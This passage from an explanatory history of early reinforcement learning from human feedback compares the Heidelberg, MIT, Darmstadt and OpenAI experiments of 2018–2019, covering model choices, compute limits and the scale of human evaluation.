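The Heidelberg study appeared in 2018, before BERT and GPT-2. A year later, the MIT team could have used a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. They noted that transformers had become a powerful alternative, but kept an older design because they hoped to train it later at the level of whole conversations. This made sense for dialogue research, but it meant giving up the kind of model that would soon make RLHF useful for many tasks.

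The learning algorithm probably mattered less. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues tested REINFORCE on much larger pre-trained models and found that it did better than PPO, the newer algorithm. This suggests that the Heidelberg group's learning rule was good enough and that its starting model and reward model were the weaker parts.

Money and computing power limited the earlier work. Kirk and colleagues describe human feedback as expensive and slow to collect, which is why so many of the early papers relied on substitutes. Gao and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning on a workstation with a four-core processor and no graphics cards, and Böhm and colleagues left BERT frozen partly because training it would have taken too many resources. OpenAI trained all 774 million parameters of GPT-2, both as the reward model and as the model that generated text.

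The largest gap in human labour between OpenAI's experiment and the earlier work was in evaluation. For its summaries alone, OpenAI reported 22 comparisons, each with 1,024 articles or posts and three labellers, for a total of about 67,600 judgements. This was more than it used to train any one of the summarisers. The two Darmstadt evaluations together used 570. Without evaluation on this scale, OpenAI might have reported only that people preferred its summaries to those of other models, and missed how poorly its labellers' choices matched its own idea of a good summary.

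Even with these advantages, the 2019 system was not the general assistant that people now associate with RLHF. According to Kirk and colleagues, OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries started with versions of GPT-3 of up to 6.7 billion parameters, already trained on example summaries. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following users' instructions, also combined example answers with human comparisons of up to nine outputs at a time. In 2019, OpenAI had also tried training on examples before reinforcement learning. That combination produced the summaries with the best ROUGE scores and far less copying, but the labellers preferred the model that copied.
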